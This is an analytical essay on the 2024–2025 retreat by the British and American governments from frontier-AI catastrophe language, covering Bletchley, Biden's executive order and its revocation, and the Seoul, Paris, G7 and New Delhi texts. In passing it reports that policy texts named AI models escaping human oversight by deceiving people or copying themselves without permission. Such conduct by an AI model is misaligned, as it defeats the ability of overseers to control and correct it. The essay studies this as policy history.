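# The 2024–2025 government retreat from frontier AI risk, and what it shows about 2023

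## What changed in 2023, and what the question asks

In 2023 several governments, led by Britain and the United States, began to describe the most advanced AI systems as a possible source of catastrophe. By early 2025 those two governments had dropped most of that language and some of the policy that went with it. The alarm of 2023 may have been a passing fashion, or officials may have still believed what they had said but stopped saying it.

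Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Frontier-risk framing is official language that presents those systems mainly as a possible source of catastrophe, through misuse or loss of human control. The 2023 turn is the adoption of that framing by several governments between spring and November 2023. The retreat is the withdrawal of that framing, and of some of the policies built on it, in 2024 and 2025.

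The change was quick, and in both countries it happened without a change of government. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that British ministers published a white paper the following March, judging it "premature to take specific regulatory action in response to foundation models", the general-purpose systems behind such chatbots. They also provided £100 million for a taskforce, mainly to build Britain's own AI capacity and spread the technology's use. Eight months after the white paper, the same prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, hosted world leaders at a summit on AI safety.

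### Four events, and what they bound anyone to do

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that calls for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern machine learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Few held public office, though Ted Lieu, a US congressman, also signed. The statement did not bind any government or present new evidence of danger. The organisers wanted to make it easier to voice the worry, and to let those who shared it see how many others did. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, its director, Dan Hendrycks, asked governments to "seriously confront" a threat to human existence, and pointed out that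 the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19 either.

Ritchie and colleagues report that the heads of those three companies met Sunak the same month and suggested that Britain could lead an international summit. Sunak announced one in June. He also turned the taskforce towards safety and put Ian Hogarth in charge of it. Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, had signed an open letter in March calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models.

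On 30 October, President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), an order to federal agencies under which developers of the most powerful models had to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. Of the four events, only this one put a legal duty on AI companies, and the duty lasted until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Sunak's summit opened two days after Biden signed, at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked in the Second World War. Twenty-eight countries, China among them, and the European Union agreed the text of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Its best-known passage concerns the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional. The verbs around that passage are soft. The signatories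 "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage". They agree to study the risks together, to build policies that may differ with national circumstances, and to meet again in 2024. Nothing in the text obliges a government to pass a law or a company to submit to a test. Rachovitsa, in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, calls it a political commitment, which seems right. (New Zealand joined it as late as October 2024, so the retreat was not uniform.)

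On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the European Union and ten companies met without China. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) presented the outcome as an agreement to work together on testing new models before release. He counted it among the summit's four achievements, along with the declaration, a scientific report led by Bengio, and further summits in South Korea and France.

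The testing would fall largely to two new public bodies. Britain's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) grew out of Hogarth's taskforce. Its mission, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Ministers gave it researchers and priority access to public computing power, and promised it yearly funding to the end of the decade if it could show it still needed the money. They gave it no power over companies. It "is not a regulator", and it would not certify systems as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release them. The American counterpart, described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), was a similar body inside NIST, the federal standards agency. It would develop standards and tests and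 support the department's work under Biden's order. Both governments removed "safety" from the institutes' names in 2025.

Apart from the money, the two teams of testers and the reporting rule, the 2023 turn toward frontier AI risk consisted of statements. Officials can easily withdraw statements, so the withdrawal is weak evidence that anyone had changed their mind. But signing a declaration that imposed no duties, as governments did in 2023, was also weak evidence of conviction.

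### Attention, belief, priority and language

When a government stops talking about a risk, any of four things may have changed. Salience is how much attention the risk gets, whatever people believe about it; newspaper coverage and questions in parliament are rough measures. Official belief is how large and how likely policymakers think the risk is. Priority is how they rank it against other aims, such as growth or military advantage. Framing is the language they use to present it.

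Suppose a minister thinks there is a one in fifty chance that AI systems will cause a catastrophe in the next twenty years, and she never revises that estimate. In 2021 nobody asks her about it, and she says nothing. By the summer of 2023 the subject is front-page news, the heads of the AI companies want to meet her, and she gives a grave speech about extinction. The subject has become more salient, but her belief about the risk is the same as it was in 2021.

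During 2024 journalists move on to other subjects, and she gives fewer such speeches. Then growth figures turn out to be poor, and her officials warn her that a law on AI developers might drive investment abroad, so she shelves it. She thinks the danger is as large as before, but growth now ranks above it, which is a change of priority. Early in 2025 an important ally starts to object to the word "safety". Her department keeps testing whether models could help someone build a biological weapon, but she tells her staff to call this national security work. This is a change of framing, to a security framing, which presents AI risk as a matter of weapons, cyber-attack, crime and hostile states.

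She still puts the risk at one in fifty, but anyone who read only her speeches would conclude that she had stopped believing in it, or had never believed in it. A colleague who had lowered his estimate from one in fifty to one in five thousand after reading some test results could have given the same speeches and shelved the same law. The two look alike to observers, who can count speeches and read budgets but have to infer beliefs.

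Sunak's main speech on AI risk, a week before the summit, shows several of these at once. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) quoted the extinction sentence in full, which is about as strong as frontier-risk framing gets. His stated belief was much milder. He called the extreme risks "uncertain and unlikely", noted that some experts think loss of control will never happen, and told the public not to lose sleep over it. He argued for acting because the outcome would be so bad and because so many of the developers were themselves giving the warning. But regulation was not a priority. Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because his government would always have a presumption in favour of innovation. Even at the height of the turn, its most prominent official voice combined alarming language with a low stated probability and a firm preference for growth over new law, so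 the later retreat will look larger to anyone who remembers only the language.

Even someone who takes the danger very seriously can favour racing without contradiction, as a game-theoretic model shows. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), models two rival states that can each race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in almost all economically relevant work) or pause. It fixes the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 per cent. Whether a state does better to race or to pause then depends on other quantities, including how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning safely. In one region of the model, called Preemption, racing is the only stable outcome even if both states accept that a mutual race will probably end in ruin, because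 each fears the other's victory more. The model is not evidence of what any minister thought in 2025.

### The question

Between the Bletchley summit in November 2023 and February 2025, British and American officials largely stopped using the language of frontier risk. Did the people who decided policy in 2023 think that frontier AI carried a real chance of catastrophe? If so, did they still think so when officials dropped that language?

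A quick argument for answering no to the first part is that these governments cannot have believed humanity might die out, because they stopped mentioning it in little more than a year and people do not get over such a belief that fast. The weak step is the assumption that officials who believe in a danger keep talking about it, and the invented minister is a counterexample. The argument still has some force, because extinction is an odd thing to rank below next year's growth, and it is reasonable to doubt an official who claims to fear it but does nothing. How much to doubt him depends on the probability he had in mind. His silence would be hard to explain if he put the chance at one in two, but if he thought extinction "uncertain and unlikely", with the harm years away and voters worried about prices, he could neglect the issue without changing his view.

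That leaves three possible answers: the officials never held the belief, they held it and lost it, or they still hold it. Those who lost it may have done so because new evidence counted against it, or because nobody around them mentioned it any more. The answer may also differ from one official to another.

The phrase "the government believed" is imprecise, because ministers, advisers and civil servants did not agree in 2023. Hogarth had publicly warned against a race to build artificial general intelligence before he worked for the state. Donelan, the minister responsible for his institute, was more guarded. Her foreword to its founding document described the existence of some of the risks as "contentious and polarising", and the text that follows attributes the fear of losing control to "some experts". US Vice President Kamala Harris argued in London on the summit's first day, before she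 joined it, that concern about AI had to go beyond "existential" fears and include bias, discrimination and disinformation (The Independent, *Harris sets out measures to tackle 'full spectrum' of AI risks*). All these people could support the declaration, as could the Chinese government, so it is weak evidence of what any one of them thought.

The people in office also changed. Sunak left office in July 2024 and Biden in January 2025, so a difference between what governments said in 2023 and in 2025 may reflect only a change of speakers. Statements by someone who held power both in 2023 and during the retreat are better evidence, because replacement cannot explain a change in that person's words. But a change of role still can, as the case of Matt Clifford shows, though he was an adviser and not a minister. He led the preparations for Bletchley under Sunak, and the Labour government that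 followed then asked him, as Ritchie and colleagues describe, to identify opportunities for using AI, which became its AI Opportunities Action Plan. The two jobs called for different language, so what he said in them doesn't tell us how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

There are five competing explanations for the retreat. The first is that official concern rose with public attention in 2023 and fell with it afterwards. The second is that the officials who believed in the risk lost office, and their successors had never believed in it. The third is that officials still believed in the risk but gave priority to competing with China and for investment. The fourth is that the alarm of 2023 was a mistake, and governments corrected it. The fifth is that governments took their view of the risk from the companies building the technology, and changed their language when those companies changed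 theirs.

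## The revocation of Biden's executive order on AI

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. Most of the order had little to do with catastrophic risk, and neither did Trump's stated reasons for revoking it, so the revocation alone doesn't show that Washington had stopped worrying about frontier AI.

### How the order reached AI companies

An executive order can impose duties on private companies only where Congress has already passed a law allowing it. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets presidents ensure that American industry can supply the national defence, including by demanding reports and records from companies. In section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, he gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start using this power on AI developers.

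The duty applied to any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". Biden defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. He gave three examples: helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws for cyber-attacks; and escaping human control through deception. The third example put the fear of losing control of AI into an American legal definition. The definition covered models even if their developers had added safeguards.

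Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so Biden's order used computing power as a stand-in until the Commerce Department set its own criteria. The reporting duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners also had to report computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster at that limit would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real clusters run well below their maximum, so they would take longer.

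Companies above the reporting threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the training from attack, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they guarded those weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it can do. Until NIST issued guidance on these tests, this meant the results of any tests the company had already run on biological weapons, software exploits, attempts to influence events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 did not require models to pass any test or give officials the power to stop a training run or delay a release.

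The order's reporting requirement applied to few companies. In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent version, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, and noted that the computing threshold was higher than all or virtually all models then in use had needed.

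The Defense Production Act also shaped how the bureau justified collecting the information. The bureau had to show that it wanted the information for national defence, so its officials first cited missile launchers and surveillance satellites, and argued that the armed forces would need American models that were reliable and hard to hack. The last concern they raised was that hostile states or terrorists might use such models to build weapons. Biden's officials were therefore already framing frontier AI as a security issue in 2024, partly because they had little choice under the statute.

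People could object to much of Biden's order without having a view on whether AI might kill people in large numbers. The reporting duty fills less than one of the order's 36 pages in the Federal Register. Safety and security was the first of eight principles, and the others covered innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. Biden also told agencies to ease visas for foreign AI specialists and to find ways of labelling AI-made images. In the opening section, he listed fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs and weaker competition before national security. He did not mention catastrophe there, though Sunak had quoted the extinction statement in full four days earlier.

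### The reasons Trump gave

At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, weeks after Biden signed the order, Trump promised to cancel it on his first day back in office and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech (The Washington Times, 2024). This was about a month after the Bletchley summit, when official alarm was close to its height, so his opposition cannot have resulted from that alarm fading.

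The Republican Party (2024) adopted the pledge in its platform on 8 July. None of the platform's twenty opening promises concerns AI. The passage on AI is two sentences long and comes between those on cryptocurrency and space travel in the chapter on the economy. Republicans promised to repeal the order, which they called "dangerous" and said held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. In its place they supported AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

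Trump revoked Biden's AI order through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. The Federal Register's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) gives the text, and the figure of 78 is Trump's own, from the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The AI order takes up one line of the list, item (ggg), between an order on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. Trump justified the whole list by citing diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", and gave no reason specific to AI.

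Three days later Trump signed a second order, Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He made it national policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He told his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy. Fortune (2025) noted that he did not name any policy that was hindering AI.

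The fullest explanation is in a fact sheet issued the same day, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025). In it, Trump's staff objected to "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" that would stifle private innovation and threaten America's technological lead. Trump made the same argument in a December 2025 order against state AI laws, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where he described Biden's order as an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

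The word "unnecessarily" is the closest any of this comes to a judgement about risk. A reporting duty might be unnecessary because the danger is imaginary, because reports do nothing to reduce a real danger, or because companies would share their results anyway. Trump's staff did not explain which they meant. The Bureau of Industry and Security had estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all the companies together. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or eight weeks of one employee's time. Agencies have some reason to make such estimates low, and a company might have worried more about where the reports could lead than about the hours. Still, a duty of this size probably was not paralysing anyone. The complaint makes more sense as an objection to the whole 36-page order, or to government oversight in general.

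In these texts, Trump and his party neither denied nor affirmed that AI could cause a catastrophe. The revocation was an obvious occasion for him to say the danger was exaggerated, and he did not. This is only slight evidence against the idea that disbelief was his motive, because presidents seldom argue a case in executive orders, and he gave no separate reasons for the other 77 items on the list.

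### What lapsed, and what came back

Revoking an order does not undo what agencies have done under it. The Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to the leading developers on 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, and according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the department had received the first answers by the time it proposed the permanent rule. Defense One (2024) reported that by July 2024 the order had also led to guidance on how agencies may use AI in high-risk settings such as government benefits, and to a final rule on discrimination by AI systems in health programmes. The government kept what it had learned from the survey. Guidance and rules stay in force until an agency changes them, so Trump needed the second order as well as the first.

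Trump did not scrap all of Biden's AI policy. He gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise its two memoranda, one on agencies' use of AI and one on their purchases of it. His 20 January list of revocations left out Biden's national security memorandum on AI, though he ordered a review of all national security memoranda from the Biden years. The list also left out an order on AI infrastructure that Biden had signed six days earlier, which remained in force until July 2025, according to the notes in CounselStack's copy of the US Code.

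The continuing duty to report did lapse. The September 2024 proposal would have made companies notify the bureau every quarter of any training run above 10²⁶ operations that they had carried out or planned for the next six months, and then answer its questions within 30 days. AGORA (2024), a database of AI laws and policies, lists the proposal as not finalised. No final rule followed, and the department seems never to have formally withdrawn the proposal, but the order it was meant to carry out has been revoked. A later administration could send out the survey again, because Congress has kept the Defense Production Act and an older presidential order delegates its use to the Commerce Department.

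Much of the rest returned in July 2025, in the plan Trump had requested in Executive Order 14179. The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan* counts more than 90 policy goals in the White House's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), whose main theme is deregulation. TIME reported that Trump's officials wanted agencies to find and repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment". They also threatened to limit federal AI funding for states whose laws they considered too burdensome.

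The same officials included a section on keeping the government "at the Forefront of Evaluating National Security Risks in Frontier Models". They wrote that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks, and named cyber-attacks and the development of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which were the first two items in Biden's definition. They assigned the testing to CAISI, the renamed US AI Safety Institute, which would work with developers by agreement. To address cyber risk, they proposed a centre through which operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure could share warnings about AI-related threats.

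Trump's officials went further than Biden on biosecurity. Biden's order told agencies that fund biological research to require grantees to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and it accepted a supplier's own attestation as proof. Trump's officials wanted the same condition on federal research money, but with enforcement instead of voluntary attestation.

The plan concedes that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, which makes its behaviour hard to predict and is a problem where lives are at stake. It recommends a government research programme on interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs), methods of keeping AI systems under control, and resistance to attack. This is as close as the plan comes to the third item in Biden's definition, the model that deceives its overseers, and it treats the matter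 as an engineering problem for defence users rather than a possible catastrophe.

Between the order and the plan, the government kept its interest in weapons and cyber-attacks, and in one case proposed a stricter rule. It dropped the legal duty on AI developers, the provisions on civil rights, and the language of AI as a danger in itself. Officials who thought the whole subject was hype would probably not have asked for tests of whether frontier models could help someone build a biological weapon. But making a recommendation takes little commitment, and many of the plan's more than 90 goals may matter little to anyone in the White House.

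Part of the reporting arrangement returned in June 2026 in voluntary form. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump ordered a classified process for measuring models' cyber-attack capabilities and identifying "covered frontier models". Their developers could then join a voluntary framework and give the government early access to the models. He also specified that the order does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit. Measured capability replaced Biden's computing threshold, but the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, while Biden had also asked about biological weapons and self-replication. Early access goes further than Biden's order, which required only reports.

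### An order as evidence of belief

A president can sign an executive order, or cancel a predecessor's, without a vote in Congress. Congress had passed no law equivalent to Executive Order 14110, so the American reporting duty depended entirely on who was president. Adam Thierer, quoted in the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, thought the White House should never have tried to make AI law "by executive decree". A person can agree with him on that point and still think the danger is serious.

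Biden's party did not control the House of Representatives in 2023 or 2024, so his reliance on an order instead of a law reflects the makeup of Congress more than any lack of concern on his part. His officials' actions are better evidence of the administration's concern. They stretched a law written for wartime industry to cover chatbot developers, which invited a legal challenge. They met the 90-day deadline for the survey. Ten months after the signing, and two months after Republicans promised repeal, they tried to make the duty permanent. They probably would not have done so if they had lost interest in frontier risk during 2024.

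Officials were slow to write the rule, though. The bureau published its draft in September 2024 and took comments until 11 October, 25 days before the election, and Biden left office with the rule unfinished. A final rule would have been harder for Trump to remove than an order, because an agency must normally propose the repeal and invite comments on it, which takes months. Officials who thought a catastrophe likely within a few years would probably have started sooner. They may have been in no hurry because the survey had already given them most of what they wanted to know and at most 15 companies were involved. Still, the pace is consistent with officials thinking the risk was real but fairly remote, much as Sunak described it.

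Trump's decision is weaker evidence of what policymakers believed in 2023, because he held no office that year and had never adopted the frontier-risk framing. He had promised thirteen months earlier to revoke the order, and doing so did not require anyone who had believed in the danger to change their mind.

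## The Paris summit and Vance's speech

Three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The international retreat had begun before his speech. Governments had dropped the word "safety" from the name of the summits nine months earlier, while Biden and Sunak were still in office, and the final text of the Paris summit was circulating before Vance spoke.

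### Seoul widens the agenda

Britain and South Korea chaired the Seoul summit, the follow-up to Bletchley, on 21 and 22 May 2024, more than five months before the American election. On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). They described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals" and looked forward to an "AI Action Summit" in France. They referred to a broad range of risks but did not name any catastrophe.

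The next day, by contrast, ministers from 27 countries and the EU described the danger in more detail than the Bletchley signatories had, in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They recognised that a model might help "non-state actors" to make or use chemical or biological weapons. They also put the fear of losing control in technical terms, recognising that a model might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Safety takes up six numbered paragraphs of the statement, innovation four and inclusivity three.

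The ministers' text suggests that governments in Seoul added growth to the agenda without taking the dangers already on it less seriously. Still, the frightening passages had been demoted slightly, from a document for leaders to one for ministers.

The ministers put off their hardest task, agreeing on risk thresholds. A risk threshold is the point at which a model becomes severely dangerous unless its developer adds safeguards. Governments might agree that a model has crossed one when it gives a chemistry student real help with making a nerve agent. The ministers planned to identify these thresholds with companies and researchers, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France. In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government presented this as an agreement to develop shared thresholds, which is firmer than what the ministers had signed.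 Donelan called the Seoul agreements the beginning of "Phase Two of our AI Safety agenda".

Companies promised more than governments did. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, China's Zhipu and France's Mistral, agreed to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to assess its frontier models for risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. Each also promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be "intolerable", explain how it would stay below them, and publish a safety framework by the French summit. It would not develop or deploy a model "at all" if no safeguard could keep the model's risk below the thresholds.

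Taken literally, that last promise goes further than Biden's order, which gave nobody the power to stop a training run. But each company would set its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and could later change its approach if it publicly explained why. It could also withhold commercially sensitive details from the public, though it was still supposed to share them, "as appropriate", with trusted bodies such as its home government. The commitments were voluntary, and no outside body was responsible for checking compliance. British officials continued this work after Labour won the July 2024 election. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that they added more organisations to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

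### Paris, 10 and 11 February 2025

President Emmanuel Macron and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-hosted the third summit. The day before it opened, Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. On the second day, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a plan to raise €200 billion across the EU.

The final statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full, shows the other French aims. Its six priorities include wider access to AI, less concentrated markets, better effects on jobs, and AI that is "sustainable for people and the planet". The signatories also announced a platform to support AI projects in the public interest and noted that a summit had discussed AI's energy use for the first time.

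The signatories mentioned safety mostly in a list of adjectives, saying AI should be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". In one paragraph they commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and noted the voluntary commitments that came out of them. They then promised to keep addressing one danger, the risk to "information integrity", which roughly means disinformation. They did not mention chemical or biological weapons, or models that escape oversight. Nor did they mention the thresholds that ministers had hoped to bring to this meeting, or the scientific report on AI risk that Bengio's team had finished in time for it.

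French and Indian ministers had both signed the Seoul text. Macron and Modi were in power during both the Seoul and Paris summits, so a change of leader cannot explain the change of language in those two countries. But neither man had made frontier risk his cause as Sunak had, and hosts have a lot of say over what a summit discusses. Britain chaired or co-chaired the only two summits that produced passages on catastrophe. That counts against the idea of a deep international consensus in 2023. Many governments may simply have been willing to sign what the British proposed.

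Vance's speech cannot have caused the omission. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that EU delegations had a text ready for adoption on 7 February, four days before he spoke. American diplomats may have pressed for changes before then, since Trump had been in office for nearly three weeks. The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK's stance on 'opportunity and security'* (2025) mentions reports that they questioned the wording, but they apparently disputed the words "sustainable" and "inclusive", which both stayed in the statement's title.

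Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed, according to the list that Canada published. (Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* counts 61 countries.) China signed, although it had attended the Seoul summit without signing the ministers' statement. Getting so many countries to sign may have required a bland text, though China had also signed the Bletchley declaration, which included the word "catastrophic".

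The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration. The American government declined to give its reasons, the Law Gazette reported, so observers had to infer them from Vance's speech. A British government spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* agreed with much of the text but said it had too little "practical clarity on global governance" and not enough on "harder questions around national security". Downing Street denied that it was following Washington, and the government pointed out that it had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity. Twycross (2025), a minister who had taken a question on the refusal in the House of Lords, repeated the explanation almost word for word that July.

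Britain said the text dealt too little with danger, while Vance complained of too much caution. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the text the UK government disagreed with.

### What Vance argued

Vance spoke on 11 February for about fifteen and a half minutes. The speech runs to 2,364 words in Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), and the word "safety" appears five times.

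He announced four points:

- American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and America would be the partner of choice for other countries.
- Excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".
- American AI would stay free of ideological bias and would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship".
- The administration would keep AI on a "pro-worker growth path".

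None of these is about catastrophic risk. The only two laws Vance attacked by name were the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online content, and the GDPR, its data protection regulation. He did not mention Biden's order, extinction, biological weapons or loss of control.

Vance's best-known line, about halfway through the speech, was that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by reliable power plants and chip factories. By calling the worry hand-wringing, he dismissed it as useless, which is different from calling it baseless. His claim was about what to prioritize to win a race.

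Vance made few claims about how dangerous AI is. In the clearest, he denied that it threatens jobs, saying AI "will never replace human beings" and that industry leaders who talk about replacing workers "miss the point". He was more willing to describe danger from abroad. He argued that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and said his administration would protect American AI and chips from theft and "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". He would have had no reason to say this if he thought of AI as merely handy software. But he did not specify the capabilities, and since his examples were mostly spying and propaganda, the phrase is poor evidence that he had anything like a man-made pandemic in mind.

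Vance questioned the motives of large companies that ask for regulation. He said those demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often those who already had "an incumbent advantage in the market". When such a company asks for safety rules, he argued, politicians should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. The question is sensible, because a large firm can absorb the cost of paperwork and testing more easily than a start-up can. But a company can profit from a rule and still be right about the danger, so the argument gives no reason to think the danger is small. Anyone who thinks the developers' own warnings are self-serving should still give them less weight as evidence, and Sunak had cited those warnings as a reason to act.

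Vance had held this suspicion of big technology firms for some time. *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, by Tasioulas, Cofone and Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, points out that he had once called for breaking up Google. The three scholars doubt that the administration shares his concern for fair markets, since its new competition chief was retreating from his predecessor's tough policies.

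Near the end, Vance described holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He called such weapons "dangerous in the wrong hands" but tools for liberty and prosperity in the right ones, and he counted AI among the things "that could be conceived of as dangerous". He then made his only concession, that his argument "doesn't mean, of course, that all concerns about safety go out the window", but added that "focus matters".

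Vance's comparison of AI to a sword covers misuse by an enemy but not loss of control, since a sword does nothing until somebody picks it up. The ministers in Seoul, by contrast, had worried about models that act without permission. It is unclear whether Vance left this risk out on purpose.

The BBC fairly summarised him as wanting growth policies "prioritised over safety". He ranked growth above safety but gave no estimate of the risk. The speech is consistent with believing an AI catastrophe is impossible, or with believing it is possible but less urgent than beating China. Vance was a senator from Ohio in 2023 and, like Trump, had no part in that year's turn towards frontier AI risk, so even a flat denial of the risk would not have shown that he had changed his mind.

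### Six texts on one measure

Declarations like these are so long and vague that a reader can find a phrase to support almost any interpretation. A narrower test is whether the signatories named catastrophic misuse, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, or loss of human control. Two later texts help show whether Paris was an exception.

In June 2025 the G7 leaders agreed a statement on "AI for prosperity" (G7, 2025). They promised to speed up the use of AI in public services, help small businesses adopt it and deal with its energy demand. They referred to harms as "negative externalities", economists' term for costs that fall on third parties. The word "safe" appears once, in the name of an earlier plan about AI at work.

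The G7 Research Group counts 47 commitments on AI at that summit and describes a deliberate shift away from risk. It counts 24 at the 2018 G7 summit, which Canada also hosted and Trump also attended, and 21 of those dealt with risks. A third of the 24 promoted gender equality, so the 2018 leaders were very unlikely to have been thinking mainly of catastrophe. But the comparison suggests that Trump's presence alone doesn't necessarily keep AI's risks out of a joint statement.

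The next summit in the Bletchley series, called the AI Impact Summit, took place in New Delhi in February 2026. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries among those that endorsed its declaration, including the United States, Britain and China. They wrote that it "remains important" to understand AI's "potential security aspects" and spoke well of "industry-led voluntary measures". The words "safe" and "safety" do not appear in the text. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

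| Text | Who agreed to it | Catastrophic misuse or loss of control | US and Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional | Both signed |
| Seoul leaders, 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Not named | Both signed |
| Seoul ministers, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Chemical and biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Both signed |
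| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Not named | Neither signed |
| G7, June 2025 | G7 leaders | Not named | Both signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Not named | Both signed |

The first text without such a passage came from the leaders' session in Seoul, when the American and British governments of 2023 were still in office. The text their ministers signed the next day included one, but no later text in the table does. This measure covers only wording, and the Seoul leaders presumably knew what their ministers would sign.

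The last column casts doubt on Britain's explanation for refusing to sign in Paris. Britain said the text was unclear on governance and weak on national security, but it signed the New Delhi declaration, which was no clearer on governance and gave security a few guarded lines. In all six cases Britain did what the United States did, which fits a wish to stay close to Washington better than it fits the official explanation.

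Six texts are a small sample, and for the first three the two governments broadly agreed anyway. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* argues for domestic causes, against the common view that the UK government wanted to avoid American tariffs. Tasioulas and colleagues think, probably rightly, that the causes included both alignment with the US government and an older British preference for lighter rules than the EU's.

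### Two kinds of disappointment

Much of the argument in Paris was about regulation in general. Macron defended it ("We need these rules for AI to move forward"), but DW reported that in his closing address, after Vance had left, he too favoured cutting red tape. Afterwards, Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact told the BBC that by refusing to sign, Britain risked its "hard-won credibility" as a leader on safe AI. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal because it kept open the chance of working closely with the Americans.

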